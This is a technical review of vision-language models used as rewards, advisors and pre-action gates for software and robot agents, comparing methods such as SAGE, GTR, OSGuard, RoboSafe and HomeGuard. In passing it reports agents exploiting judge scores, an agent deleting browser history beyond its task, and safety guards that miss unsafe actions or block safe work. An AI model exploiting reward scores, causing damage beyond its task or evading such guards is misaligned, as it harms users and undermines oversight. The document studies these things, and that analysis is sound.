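ADMIRE's headline gain of more than 10 points on AndroidWorld is relative to the untrained model. Compared with the better of the two ordinary rewards, outcome and process, the gain is 3.5 points for the smaller model and 4.3 for the larger one. On the same benchmark, the ordinary process reward does slightly better than the outcome reward for the smaller model but worse for the larger one. On MobileMiniWob++, the larger model got worse after training on outcomes alone, but not after training with either form of step reward.

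If sparse rewards are the problem, the benefit should be largest on long tasks. On the tasks that Zheng and colleagues class as hard, the base model succeeded 14.3% of the time. Outcome training lowered that rate to 9.5%, the ordinary process reward left it unchanged, and ADMIRE raised it to 19.0%. These results fit the argument, but the percentages match three, two and four successes on 21 tasks, and a difference of one task is weak evidence.

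ADMIRE also can't help with a task until the agent has completed it once, because the milestones come from a successful run. It is only partly evidence for a vision-language judge, since neither of its models has to judge a screenshot at each step. The language model that writes the milestones works from the record of a run, and the model that matches them compares texts. If a tap misses its target, the description of the intended action may still match the milestone. A VLM that compares the screens before and after an action, as *VisCritic* does, could notice that nothing had changed.

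## The case for letting the judge recommend actions

A reward scores an action the agent has already tried, so it can't help until the agent happens to try something good. ADMIRE, for example, can't help with a task until the agent has completed it once. People who want the judge to recommend actions start from this problem, because a recommendation can name a good action that the agent might never have found by chance.

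*Selective Agent Guidance via Entropy* (Bonetta, Merler and colleagues, 2026) introduces a card game, CardMaze, that shows how much this can matter. Each screen shows four cards and a prompt card, and the agent has to pick the card whose suit matches the prompt. The agent receives a reward only after five correct picks in a row, and a mistake resets the count. Five random picks are all correct with probability $(1/4)^5$, or about 1 in 1,000. If the agent follows an advisor that is right 60% of the time, the probability rises to $0.6^5$, or about 1 in 13. The agent still plays poorly, but it finds enough rewards for reinforcement learning to use.

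Advocates also like that the agent still learns from the task's own reward. If the judge recommends a bad action, the agent gets little reward for following it and can learn to do something else. When the judge sets the reward instead, its mistakes about what counts as success become part of what the agent is trained to do. However, recommending actions still requires somebody to supply a task reward. That is hard for a task like "fold the shirt neatly", which is why people wanted a VLM as judge in the first place.

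### Four uses of advice

Papers use "guidance" and "advice" for designs that work quite differently. In the alarm example, where the screen reads 7:30 and the right move is to set the minutes to 00, the differences look like this:

| Where the advice goes | What happens at this step | When the agent needs the advisor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent's input | The agent reads "set the minutes to 00" and may tap "OK" anyway | During use |
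| The environment, in the agent's place | The program sets the minutes to 00 itself | During training |
| The training target | The agent taps "OK", and a later update makes setting the minutes more likely | During training |
| The value estimate | The agent taps "OK", and a later update raises the estimated value of setting the minutes | During training |

Advice is a recommendation in the narrow sense of $h_t$ only when it is in the agent's input. The other designs use advice only during training, so the trained agent acts without the judge, as it does after training with reward. Most of the evidence concerns these designs, and several systems combine two of them.

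### Advice carried out in the agent's place

In the game FrozenLake, an agent crosses an icy grid to reach a present without falling into a hole. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching the present and 0 otherwise. In *Guiding Reinforcement Learning with Selective Vision-Language Model Supervision*, Merler, Bonetta and Magnini let a small VLM choose the move whenever the agent was unsure, and the training algorithm, PPO, treated that move as the agent's own. The VLM consistently failed when it played alone. With its help, the agent learned to reach the present almost every time in all five training runs, while in some runs without help it almost never did.

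New calls to the VLM stopped after about 18,000 of the 500,000 training steps. The agent may still have been relying on advice after that, because the program stored the VLM's answers and reused them when the agent returned to the same state. The map never changed, so the agent could succeed by memorising one route.

SAGE, the method of Bonetta and colleagues, is the successor to this design. It measures how unsure the agent is by the entropy of its policy, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

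$$\hat{H}_t = -\frac{1}{\log |\mathcal{A}|} \sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \pi(a \mid o_t) \log \pi(a \mid o_t)$$

Here $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of possible actions. If there are four actions and each has a probability of 25%, $\hat{H}_t$ is 1. If one has 70% and the others 10% each, it is about 0.68. If one has 95% and the others split the rest equally, it is about 0.18. When $\hat{H}_t$ exceeds a threshold, the program prompts the VLM with the current image for a single action and carries out that action. Otherwise the agent chooses its own action. The threshold was 0.75 for most tasks and 0.25 for CardMaze.

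The agent then has to learn from the advised steps, and PPO is badly suited to this. Suppose the VLM picks an action to which the agent gives a probability of 1%. PPO's band of 0.8 to 1.2 removes the incentive to raise that probability above 1.2% in one round of updates, however well the action turned out. SAGE therefore trains the policy with PPO only on the agent's own steps. On advised steps it uses behavioural cloning, which makes the policy more likely to repeat a given action:

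$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{clone}} = -\,w_t \log \pi(a_t \mid o_t), \qquad w_t = \min\left(e^{\hat{A}_t / 0.5},\; 20\right)$$

The weight $w_t$ depends on the advantage $\hat{A}_t$, which comes from the task's reward. Advice with an advantage of +0.5 gets a weight of about 2.7, and advice with −0.5 gets about 0.37.

Unlike its predecessor, SAGE was run on a new FrozenLake map in every game. The other tasks were CardMaze, three grid-world tasks (fetching an object, going to a door and crossing a gap in lava), and EZPoints, in which the agent uses two cards to build an arithmetic expression equal to 12. Bonetta and colleagues also ran a shorter test in ALFWorld, a simulated household. They tested every trained agent without the VLM. The figures are average returns, with a maximum of 10 for EZPoints and 1 for FrozenLake and CardMaze. The oracle is a rule-based program that replaces the VLM as advisor.

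| Task | PPO without advice | VLM acting alone | SAGE | SAGE with oracle | Steps with a VLM query (SAGE) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrozenLake | 0.000 | 0.117 | 0.103 | 0.697 | 1.7% |
| EZPoints | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 10.000 | 1.2% |
| CardMaze | 0.007 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.663 | 13.3% |
| Fetch | 0.075 | 0.310 | 0.122 | 0.456 | 2.7% |
| GoToDoor | 0.131 | 0.127 | 0.147 | 0.268 | 1.5% |
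| LavaGap | 0.945 | 0.083 | 0.688 | 0.945 | 2.0% |
| ALFWorld | 0.111 | 0.108 | 0.150 | 0.100 | 26.9% |

The best result by far is on CardMaze, where the VLM, Qwen3.5-27B, never won alone, yet the agent it advised played perfectly. Qwen may pick the right card more often than any other card, but not often enough to get five right in a row. Cloning would then average out its errors, much as a reward model averages out noisy labels. Bonetta and colleagues don't test this explanation.

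The other gains are small or absent. On GoToDoor, the difference from PPO is about as large as the variation between training runs. On Fetch, the agent learned to do much less than its advisor could. On LavaGap, PPO solved the task without advice, and adding advice made the agent worse. Each figure also averages the best evaluation from each of three training runs, which inflates the scores of every method that learns.

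A developer can't choose a VLM advisor just by checking how well it performs the task itself. Gemma3-27B did far worse than Qwen when it played EZPoints alone, with an average return of −3.4, but SAGE reached the maximum of 10 with Gemma's advice and 0 with Qwen's. The advisor still needs some competence, since random advice never beat PPO without advice.

The oracle runs are the clearest evidence that advice can lead an agent to successes it would rarely find by chance. Bonetta and colleagues extended training from 100,000 steps to 5 million. PPO without advice stayed near zero on FrozenLake, EZPoints and CardMaze, while SAGE with the oracle reached or nearly reached the maximum on all three. More training evidently doesn't replace good advice on these tasks, although the advice in this test came from an oracle rather than a VLM.

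Without the cloning term, returns fell on every task, even with the oracle. But SAGE's PPO update skips advised steps. If it still skipped them in this test, the policy had no direct way to learn from the advice once the cloning term was gone, so the result is weak evidence about the earlier design, in which PPO did learn from advised steps. The weights $w_t$ made no consistent difference compared with plain cloning.

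Bonetta and colleagues also compared advice with reward directly, using Qwen for both. The reward method, *RL-VLM-F*, scored below SAGE on all six tasks outside ALFWorld. Grid worlds are hard for RL-VLM-F because the two images it compares may differ by a single square.

### Advice as a training target

The program doesn't have to carry out the advice at all. Xia, Peng and colleagues, in *COVR*, have a VLM suggest an action $a_{v,t}$ at every step, while the agent always carries out its own action $a_{r,t}$. Training adds the squared distance between the two to the agent's usual loss:

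$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}} + \lambda \left\| a_{v,t} - a_{r,t} \right\|^2$$

For a car, each action might be a pair of numbers for steering and acceleration, and the extra term pulls the agent's pair towards the VLM's. This design loses some of the benefit that advocates claim for advice, because a good suggestion can't lead to a success until the policy has moved close enough to act on it. It also prevents the VLM from crashing the car directly with a bad suggestion.

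COVR trains the advisor too, using the agent's more successful runs. In a simulated motorway scenario, the VLM alone scored −11, a standard learner called SAC scored 69, and COVR, which builds on SAC, scored 248. The best method without a VLM scored 227. With three training runs and a standard deviation of 81 for COVR, that 21-point gap could easily be chance.

The action-advisor method in *Teaching RL Agents to Act Better* asks for advice far less often. It queries GPT-5 at only a few points in training and adds a cloning term for the suggested actions to the agent's loss:

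$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{advice}} = -\,\lambda\, g \log \pi(a_{\text{VLM}} \mid o)$$

In tasks with a fixed list of actions, the switch $g$ is 0 if the agent's value estimates already rank the suggested action highest, and 1 otherwise. Without the switch, the ordinary loss and the advice would both push the policy toward the same action, and the policy would settle on it too quickly. For continuous actions such as arm movements, $g$ is 0 when the suggestion is close to what the policy would do.

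The method drops the advice term from the loss after a cutoff step, and from then on the agent learns only from the task's reward. The cutoff was 30,000 steps for most tasks, in runs of up to 500,000, so the advice affected the loss for as little as 6% of training. The paper concludes that the method leaves the optimal policy unchanged. That is true of the agent's objective after the cutoff, but the early advice still shapes the experience the agent collects, and so perhaps the policy it ends up with.

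On a drawer-opening task, a cutoff of 20,000 steps gave the agent less help early on, and a cutoff of 40,000 left it too reliant on the suggestions, though the differences were fairly small. A weight of $\lambda = 50$ worked best on that task and 100 was clearly worse, but the main experiments used 10.

The method also trained a real robot arm without demonstrations. The arm learned to reach a target in about 3,000 interactions and to push a cube into place in 30,000 to 50,000.

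The largest advantage of recommending actions over VLM rewards is that it needs far fewer samples. In the comparison, GPT-5 received three batches of 500 steps, or 1,500 samples, while *RL-VLM-F* used 640,000 and ERL-VLM used 250,000. Success rates were similar on two of the three tasks and higher with advice on Sweep Into. However, the advised agent still depends on a coded reward, which *RL-VLM-F* doesn't need.

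### Advice built into the value estimate

Many agents learn a critic, $Q(o, a)$, which estimates the total future reward from taking action $a$ after observation $o$. The policy then learns to choose actions with high estimates. Qu, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Found-RL*, put a VLM's advice into the critic of a simulated car. When a suggestion is available, training adds a value-margin term:

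$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{VMR}} = \left( Q(o_t, a_t^{\text{VLM}}) - \left[ Q(o_t, a_t) + \Delta \right] \right)^2$$

Training treats the part in square brackets as a fixed target. Suppose the critic's estimate is 5 for the agent's own action and 4 for the suggested one, and the margin $\Delta$ is 1. The target for the suggested action is then 6, so training raises its estimate and makes the policy more likely to choose it.

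This works badly once the agent follows the advice. If $a_t$ and $a_t^{\text{VLM}}$ are the same action, the target for that action is its own current value plus $\Delta$, so however high the estimate already is, the term pushes it higher. The critic's ordinary loss, $\frac{1}{2}(Q - y_t)^2$, pulls the estimate back towards $y_t$, which is the reward received plus the next step's estimated value times a discount factor $\gamma$. With a weight of $\lambda$ on the margin term, the two forces balance at

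$$Q = y_t + 2 \lambda \Delta$$

The estimate is therefore too high by $2\lambda\Delta$. Since $y_t$ contains the next step's estimate, which is also too high, the errors add up along the run. If the agent followed advice at every step, the total error would approach $2\lambda\Delta / (1 - \gamma)$, or $200\lambda\Delta$ with the common choice of $\gamma = 0.99$.

Qu and colleagues therefore reduce the weight during training, along half a cosine wave:

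$$\lambda = \lambda_{\text{end}} + (\lambda_{\text{start}} - \lambda_{\text{end}}) \cdot \frac{1 + \cos(\pi p)}{2}$$

where $p$ rises from 0 to 1. As the weight falls, the estimates return towards the rewards the car actually receives. The decay also gives the agent room to explore, since a strong margin term keeps pulling it back to the VLM's choice.

Their experiments used two learning algorithms, DrQv2 and the generally weaker SAC, and two driving benchmarks. They also tried CLIP as a source of reward, which allows a comparison on the same platform. The figures are the percentage of routes the car completed, averaged over three training runs:

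| Agent | Leaderboard | NoCrash, training town | NoCrash, new town |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAC | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| SAC with value margin | 31 | 56 | 47 |
| DrQv2 | 38 | 66 | 77 |
| DrQv2 with value margin | 60 | 56 | 69 |
| DrQv2 with CLIP reward | 57 | 65 | 71 |

Advice greatly improved the weaker learner on both benchmarks. It helped the stronger learner on Leaderboard but not on NoCrash, where it may have hurt it. For the stronger learner, the CLIP reward did about as well as advice on Leaderboard and slightly better on NoCrash, so these results don't favour advice over reward for an agent that already learns well.

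The advisor in these experiments was also a specialized VLM, which Qu and colleagues had fine-tuned on recordings from expert driving programs. These recordings and the data for fine-tuning CLIP totaled about 1.37 million steps. Such recordings wouldn't exist for a new task, and if they did exist, a developer could use them to train an agent by imitation.

The design makes it practical to use a slow VLM. The VLM makes little more than one decision per second, while the finished driving agent makes about 500. The car never waits for a suggestion, so the VLM can work in the background, and the program attaches each answer to the right step when it arrives. SAGE, by contrast, has to stop and wait whenever it sends a query.

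### Correcting the agent's reasoning

Some agents are VLMs themselves and write out a thought before each action. *GTR* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained such an agent on a card game that requires combining four cards into a formula that equals 24. When only its actions were rewarded, the agent's thoughts soon became nearly identical whatever the cards were, and it kept proposing the same illegal moves. *GTR* calls this thought collapse. A larger model and twice as much training didn't prevent it.

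They first tried having a VLM score the agent's output. The average return rose somewhat, but the success rate didn't. They think this happened because a number contains too little information for an agent that rarely does anything right, and because large models are good at exploiting such scores. This is probably the most direct evidence for the advocates' argument, although it comes from one game.

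GTR uses the VLM as a corrector instead. At each step, GPT-4o reads the agent's thought, checks whether it names the right cards and heads for a valid formula, and rewrites it if not. The agent still carries out its own action. Training then combines two losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}}(\text{action}) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{clone}}(\text{corrected thought})$$

The agent solved 17.5% of games, compared with 2.5% when trained on rewards alone and 11% when trained to copy the corrected thoughts without reinforcement learning. GPT-4o itself solved 13.5% with a code tool that lists every valid formula, and 2.5% without it. When Wei and colleagues took the tool away from the corrector, the agent no longer improved. Much of the useful advice therefore came from a program that a person had written for this game.

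Fading out the corrections in GTR failed because the thoughts collapsed again. In the driving experiments the advice had to fade, probably because a driving suggestion competes with the reward over the same action, while nothing else in GTR checks whether a thought makes sense. Cloning the corrected actions as well as the thoughts also failed, because the corrector sometimes approved an action that didn't match the thought, and the agent copied the mistake instead of learning from the reward.

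The corrector runs at every training step, which makes it expensive:

| Corrector | Agent's success rate | Tokens | Approximate cost | Training time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 17.5% | 33.5 million | $464 | 86 hours |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 6.5% | 33.8 million | $92 | 110 hours |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | None (wrong output format) | 31.2 million | $20 | 56 hours |

Over 15,000 steps, GPT-4o cost about 3 cents per step. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen model cost a fifth as much but used the code tool poorly, and the agent it corrected was much weaker than the one GPT-4o corrected. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their prices matter less now than whether the corrector can use its tool.

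### Advice in the agent's input

A judge can help an agent without retraining it by putting advice in its input. This is useful because an agent that already performs well may not need retraining, and its developer may have no access to its weights. HiViG, the system in *A History-Aware Visually Grounded Critic for Computer Use Agents*, gives the agent a short summary of its progress before each action. To update the summary, the critic compares the screens before and after the last action and works out what changed. For example, it might add that the agent has opened the "Downloads" folder and found a subfolder empty. The summary helps because agents on long tasks tend to lose track and repeat steps.

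Such a summary is mild advice, since it describes the agent's current situation without recommending a next action. The critic gives more specific advice only when it gives feedback on a proposed action.

The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter critic on 20,000 examples of progress tracking and 32,000 of error analysis. They tested it with two agents on websites, Android phones and Windows desktops. The figures are average success rates in percent:

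| Help during use | Qwen3-VL-32B | Gemini-3-Flash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 31.0 | 41.4 |
| Numerical scores, better of two actions carried out | 32.4 | 41.0 |
| GUI-Critic-R1 | 32.4 | 36.1 |
| HiViG | 38.3 | 50.4 |

Choosing the better-scored of two actions barely helped, which fits the argument that scores help little when every candidate is poor. The comparison favours HiViG, though, because its critic was specially trained, while the scoring model was only prompted. HiViG also both summarises progress and checks actions. Both parts contributed in the paper's ablations, so advice before the action explains only some of the 7 to 9 point gain.

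A critic that helps one agent can hinder another. GUI-Critic-R1, a 2025 critic trained for phone screens, comments on each action before the agent carries it out. On the phone benchmark, it raised the Qwen agent's success rate from 44.2% to 49.3% but lowered Gemini's from 58.0% to 53.6%. On websites, Gemini's success rate fell from 30.5% to 22.1%.

The critic's size doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. HiViG's critic has a quarter as many parameters as the Qwen agent it helped. With critiques from the same 8-billion-parameter model, given a general critique prompt but not the special training, both agents performed slightly worse than with no help.

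## The case for letting the judge check actions before they are carried out

People who want the judge to act as a gate, approving or blocking each action, point out that an agent can ignore good advice. A gate can stop a bad action before it does harm, which matters most for actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email. It also works on an agent whose weights belong to another company, and the developer can remove it without retraining anything. A wrong verdict affects only the current run, because the gate doesn't change the agent's policy.

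### Choosing among several actions

Most agents pick their actions partly at random, so the same policy can propose several actions for a judge to re-rank. If each proposal is good with probability $p$, and the proposals are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ is good is $1 - (1 - p)^n$. For $p = 0.3$ and $n = 5$, a perfect judge would raise the chance of a good action from 30% to about 83%, while a judge that picked at random would leave it at 30%. Re-ranking can't help if the policy never proposes a good action.

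*RoVer* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) loosens that last limit with a judge that also indicates how to improve an action. The judge is used with robot policies that turn camera images and an instruction into movements. Each action consists of seven numbers: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for its rotation, and one for opening or closing it. The judge receives the images, the instruction, the robot's state and one candidate action. It returns a score and a direction in which to change the first six numbers. The judge is a small network with 0.2 billion parameters that writes no text, so its results are weak evidence about general-purpose VLMs.

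Its training data come from recorded expert actions. The program adds random noise to the position and rotation of an expert action $a_e$ to get a nearby "anchor" action $a_{\text{anc}}$. The correct direction for the anchor is

$$u = \frac{a_e - a_{\text{anc}}}{\| a_e - a_{\text{anc}} \|}$$

The program then generates two more actions, one shifted from the anchor towards the expert's side and one shifted away. Of any two actions, the one closer to the expert's counts as better, and the judge learns its scores from these pairs through the Bradley-Terry formula that *RL-VLM-F* also uses. A second loss, one minus the cosine similarity between the predicted direction and $u$, trains the judge to predict the direction. Suppose the expert moved the gripper 3 cm to the right, and a candidate moves it 3 cm to the right and 1 cm forward. The judge should give the candidate a lower score than the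 expert's action and predict a direction that points straight back.

In use, the policy proposes $N$ actions and the program adds $M$ variants, shifted in the predicted directions. The judge scores them all, and the robot carries out the highest-scoring one. In simulated tests with the same number of candidates, shifting actions in the predicted direction worked better than shifting them at random for two of the three policies.

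Those tests used CALVIN, where a robot arm has to complete five instructions in a row in a setting absent from its training data. RoVer raised the average number completed from 3.19 to 3.33 for a policy called GR-1, from 3.61 to 3.84 for Dita, and from 4.01 to 4.12 for MoDE. These gains are less certain than they look, because the figures with RoVer are the best that Dai and colleagues obtained for each policy, and the figures for Dita and MoDE alone come from a public leaderboard. When Dai and colleagues ran GR-1 themselves, they got 3.19 instead of the leaderboard's 3.06, a difference about as large as the gain from RoVer.

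The results on a real robot are more convincing. In 70 trials of picking up objects, pushing buttons and stacking bowls, successes rose from 51 to 62. Most of the gain came from trials with objects in unfamiliar positions, where successes rose from 14 to 22 out of 30.

Closeness to an expert's action is an imperfect measure of quality, as Dai and colleagues acknowledge. If the expert picked up a cup by the handle, an equally good grip on the rim gets a low score.

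### Small physical differences

A general-purpose VLM was trained on many pictures but few lists of joint angles, so other designs predict the result of each candidate action and show the VLM a picture of it. *Robot Critics that Sweat the Small Stuff* (Sudhakar, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses a video model to generate the frame in which each candidate movement would end. The VLM compares these frames two at a time and picks the one that shows more progress, and the robot carries out the candidate picked most often.

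Off-the-shelf VLMs were bad at this comparison. Gemini 3 was right 54.7% of the time on frames from eight simulated kitchen tasks, where guessing would be right half the time. GVL, the method with shuffled frames that did well on expert videos, got 53.1%, and the best earlier method got 72.1%. A gripper that is a millimetre out of place looks almost the same as one that is about to succeed. Earlier methods averaged 73% accuracy for frames more than seven seconds apart and 56% for frames one to five seconds apart. Re-ranking needs the harder kind of comparison, because candidates for the same short movement usually end in similar places.

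Sudhakar and colleagues also suspect that general VLMs have seen too few failures, since public robot datasets mostly show successes. They therefore ran the robot's own policy several times from each starting position and collected both successes and failures. Within a successful run, a later frame counts as better than an earlier one. When a success and a failure share a starting position, the frame from the success counts as better at each moment. These labels are rather crude near the start, when both runs still look alike. After training on such pairs, a VLM with 7 billion parameters reached 93.6%. A version trained only on successes reached 88.6% overall, but did much worse on pairs that included a failure.

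When the trained critic chose the actions, the policy's success rate rose by an average of 11% on real tasks and 5.9% in simulation. These gains are modest for such an accurate critic. To choose well, it needs at least one good candidate action and a video model that correctly predicts the result of each candidate.

More recent work suggests that physical errors are the important ones to catch. In *AgentRoboCritic* (Du, Kuang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Astra controlled robots directly and judged each action after the robot had carried it out. Across 12 sets of tasks, only 0.2% of failed actions involved the wrong object, category or order. Most failures involved grasping, alignment or collisions. The critic's verdicts agreed closely with human labels, but it could use frames from after the action, which showed, for example, whether the object rose with the gripper. A judge that checks actions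 before they are carried out would not have those frames.

Many VLMs misjudge contact even when they are given the whole run. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) tested four VLMs on classifying the outcomes of robot runs, and none exceeded about 63% accuracy on any of three policies. Gemini 3.1 reported contact and an attempted grasp in more than half of the runs where the gripper had touched nothing.

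Du and colleagues also found that 49.8% of successful runs contained at least one failed action, which the agent later corrected. A judge that blocked every action likely to fail would interrupt many runs that would have succeeded anyway. It may be better to block only actions whose failure the agent couldn't recover from, but these are harder to predict.

### Choosing a predicted future, or none of them

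*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) adds a way for the system to reject every candidate. Its method, Uncertainty-Aware Policy Steering, samples ten action sequences and uses a learned model of the environment to predict the outcome of each. A VLM describes each predicted outcome in words, for example "the robot inserts the block into the back right hole", and the program merges descriptions that mean the same. The VLM then answers a multiple-choice question about which description matches the user's instruction, with "none of the above" as one of the options.

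VLMs tend to be overconfident in their answers, especially when the instruction is ambiguous. Suppose a user asks for the block to go in the hole on the side of their dominant hand, and all ten predicted futures use the right-hand hole. A VLM asked directly will probably choose that hole and ignore the possibility that the user is left-handed. The method therefore has the VLM list the possible intentions $\theta$ behind the instruction $\mathcal{L}$, and combines its answers for each:

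$$P(y \mid \text{descriptions}, \mathcal{L}) = \sum_\theta P(y \mid \text{descriptions}, \theta)\, P(\theta \mid \mathcal{L})$$

Suppose the VLM assigns a 90% probability to the user being right-handed. It assigns 95% to the right-hand hole and 5% to "none" if the user is right-handed, and 5% and 95% if the user is left-handed. The overall probability of "none" is then $0.9 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 0.95 = 0.14$, which is low but no longer negligible.

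The program uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets a threshold from labelled examples, to decide which options are too unlikely to keep. For each of 80 calibration runs, it finds the lowest probability that the VLM gave to any correct option and records one minus that number. To cover the correct options 85% of the time, it takes the 69th smallest of the 80 recorded values, $\hat{q}$. From then on, it keeps every option with a probability of at least $1 - \hat{q}$. If $\hat{q}$ is 0.88, the threshold is 0.12, so both the right-hand hole and "none" remain in the example.

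If a single action is left, the robot carries it out. If several options are left, it asks the user a question. If only "none" is left, it asks a person to take over the controls and uses the corrections to train a small additional policy that adjusts the original one.

The 85% guarantee holds only if new situations resemble the calibration runs and the descriptions match what would really happen. It doesn't apply if the environment model predicts that the block will go in when it would actually jam. A poor VLM can still satisfy the guarantee by leaving many options open, but the robot then keeps asking questions. When the VLM reasoned step by step before giving its probabilities, it left so many options open that the robot asked for clarification in nearly every case.

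On a real task of putting a cup in one of two bins, an earlier steering method without calibration raised success by 45 points when instructions were clear, but by only 15 when they were ambiguous. Adding calibration and questions raised success in the ambiguous cases by another 15 points. Each condition had 20 trials, so 15 points is three trials. Yuan and colleagues gained a further 15 points on ambiguous instructions by training on human corrections, but this makes the method less simple than a gate that needs no training.

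### Three verdicts for a computer agent

A veto is simpler than selection because the agent proposes a single action. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) uses three verdicts. An action is "allowed" if it is an appropriate next step, "unrelated" if it is harmless but doesn't help with the task, and "unsafe" if it could cause a serious side effect that the task doesn't require. The judge receives the user's instruction, a screenshot, a structured list of what is on the screen, and the proposed action. If it blocks the action, it outputs a reason, and the agent proposes another action from the same screen. The run ends after three blocked proposals in a row.

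Gemini 3 Pro Preview was the most accurate of several models tested on 324 actions that people had labelled, at 79.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 60.2% and missed more than half of the unsafe actions. DeAction, an existing guard built on the same Claude model, had scored 84% on its developers' own test but scored only 58% on these actions, and it missed nearly four in five of the unsafe ones. A developer therefore can't rely on a guard's published accuracy for a different set of tasks.

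The harder test consists of 45 whole tasks in which the instruction is harmless but the computer's state makes a shortcut dangerous. In one, the user asks the agent to clear their YouTube history, and the browser also contains other history that should stay. Deleting everything would complete the task and destroy the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran the computer, with and without Gemini as its guard:

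| | Completed safely | Completed with damage | Stopped by the guard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No guard | 28 (62.2%) | 17 (37.8%) | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview as guard | 28 (62.2%) | 15 (33.3%) | 2 (4.4%) |

The guard turned one damaging run into a safe one and stopped another damaging run, but it also stopped a run that had been safe without it. This is a small benefit for a judge that is nearly 80% accurate on single actions. Gemini judged every ordinary action correctly, but all the judges did badly on actions from these riskier tasks. The details that mislead the agent, such as the extra browser history, also seem to mislead the judge.

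### Hazards in the home

*RoboSafe* (2025) protects household robots with two checks before each action. One of them, the forward check, looks for danger in the current scene. For example, turning on a microwave is normally harmless but dangerous if there is a fork inside. The guard, a VLM, lists the visible objects and retrieves similar cases from a memory. It then writes a short logical test, such as whether the object in the robot's hand is a knife, and an ordinary program runs the test. If the test finds a risk, the system blocks the action.

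A backward check compares the robot's recent actions with rules that the VLM has inferred from the instruction. A rule may require one action before another, such as removing the fork before starting the microwave. It may also require one action immediately after another, or within a set number of steps, such as turning off the stove within two steps of turning it on. When the robot is about to break a rule, the system inserts the missing action, since blocking alone wouldn't turn off a stove that is already on, and then returns to the original plan.

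The tests used three kinds of agent in a simulated house. The alternatives were ThinkSafe, which has a model assess the harm of each action, Poex, which adds safety rules to the agent's prompt, AgentSpec, which applies hand-written rules, and GuardAgent, a general guard for digital agents. The figures are percentages, averaged over the three agents:

| Guard | Hazardous tasks carried out | Safe tasks completed | Long tasks with a safety condition completed safely |
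| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 84.1 | 96.2 | 8.0 |
| ThinkSafe | 7.6 | 24.1 | 4.0 |
| Poex | 74.9 | 39.1 | 6.7 |
| AgentSpec | 66.2 | 91.2 | 6.0 |
| GuardAgent | 54.2 | 53.9 | 6.0 |
| RoboSafe | 4.8 | 89.0 | 32.0 |

ThinkSafe did nearly as well as RoboSafe on hazardous tasks, but it also prevented about three-quarters of the safe tasks, so a household would probably switch it off. RoboSafe lowered the success rate on safe tasks by about 7 points. It quadrupled the success rate on long tasks, although two-thirds of them still failed.

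These results are stronger evidence about dangerous requests than about accidents. Many of the hazardous tasks were explicit instructions to do something harmful, such as pouring water on a laptop, which is easier to recognise than an unwanted side effect of a reasonable request. RoboSafe's tests also depend on the VLM supplying correct facts. If the VLM overlooks the fork, the program will wrongly conclude that the microwave is safe, even though its logic is sound.

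In *HomeGuard*, Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) try to reduce such oversights by making the judge locate the relevant objects before it gives a verdict. The judge receives an instruction and one photograph of the room. It first draws boxes around the objects the robot is supposed to handle, then around anything nearby that could make the task dangerous, and then decides whether the task is safe. The training images include pairs that differ only in the hazard, such as a microwave with a metal bowl in one image and a ceramic bowl in the other. Training rewards the judge for correct verdicts and for boxes that match the correct ones.

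The test contained 512 dangerous scenes and 272 safe ones. The figures are percentages:

| Judge | Dangerous scenes flagged | Flagged for the right reason | Safe scenes wrongly flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 67.6 | 33.2 | 32.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0 | 39.4 | 55.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87.5 | 61.0 | 25.2 |
| HomeGuard, 4 billion parameters | 90.0 | 63.7 | 22.0 |
| HomeGuard, 8 billion parameters | 91.0 | 74.9 | 13.1 |

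GPT-4o-mini catches almost as many dangers as HomeGuard, but it also flags more than half of the safe scenes. The boxes appear to keep HomeGuard's false alarms down. When Lu and colleagues trained the smaller model without the reward for accurate boxes, it still flagged about 91% of dangerous scenes, but its false alarm rate nearly doubled, to 42.4%.

Even a 13% false-alarm rate would be high in an ordinary home, where most tasks are safe. If 10 of every 1,000 tasks were dangerous and these rates held, the larger HomeGuard would catch about 9 of them and raise about 130 false alarms. It did worse on some outside tests. On images from a simulated house, for example, it caught 81% of dangers and wrongly flagged 31% of safe scenes. Nobody has reported testing HomeGuard on a physical robot.

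The reason for a verdict matters if the agent is expected to correct the problem. When a planning agent received HomeGuard's description of the risks and their locations, the share of household tasks it completed safely rose from 29.5% to 45.7%. The judge was making a recommendation in this case, and a gate that returned only "unsafe" would have given the planner much less information.

### Shielding and the limits of a fallible check

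Gates predate VLMs, and in reinforcement learning a gate over a learned policy is called a shield. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) credits the idea to Bloem and colleagues (2015) and Alshiekh and colleagues (2018). A shield needs a finite model of the environment and a safety condition that a program can test without error. For example, a shield that has the map in FrozenLake could block any step towards a hole. Later versions also account for random events, such as slipping on the floor. If the model and the condition are right, the protection holds however badly the policy behaves.

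Ray studies what remains of this protection when some conditions depend on a judge that makes mistakes. His example is an assistant that sends emails and transfers money. A program can enforce a daily limit on transfers to each recipient by adding up the amounts, but a rule against sending personal information to strangers is harder to enforce, because somebody or something has to decide what counts as personal information.

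He proves that a gate can't enforce some rules without interfering with acceptable behaviour, even when every condition is free of error. It can do so only if every violation becomes certain at a definite moment that the gate can recognise. The transfer limit qualifies, since one particular transfer exceeds it. The rule "Every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" doesn't qualify, because when the agent proposes a payment, the gate can't know whether a confirmation will come. Allowing the payment may lead to a violation, and blocking it may stop an agent that was going to confirm.

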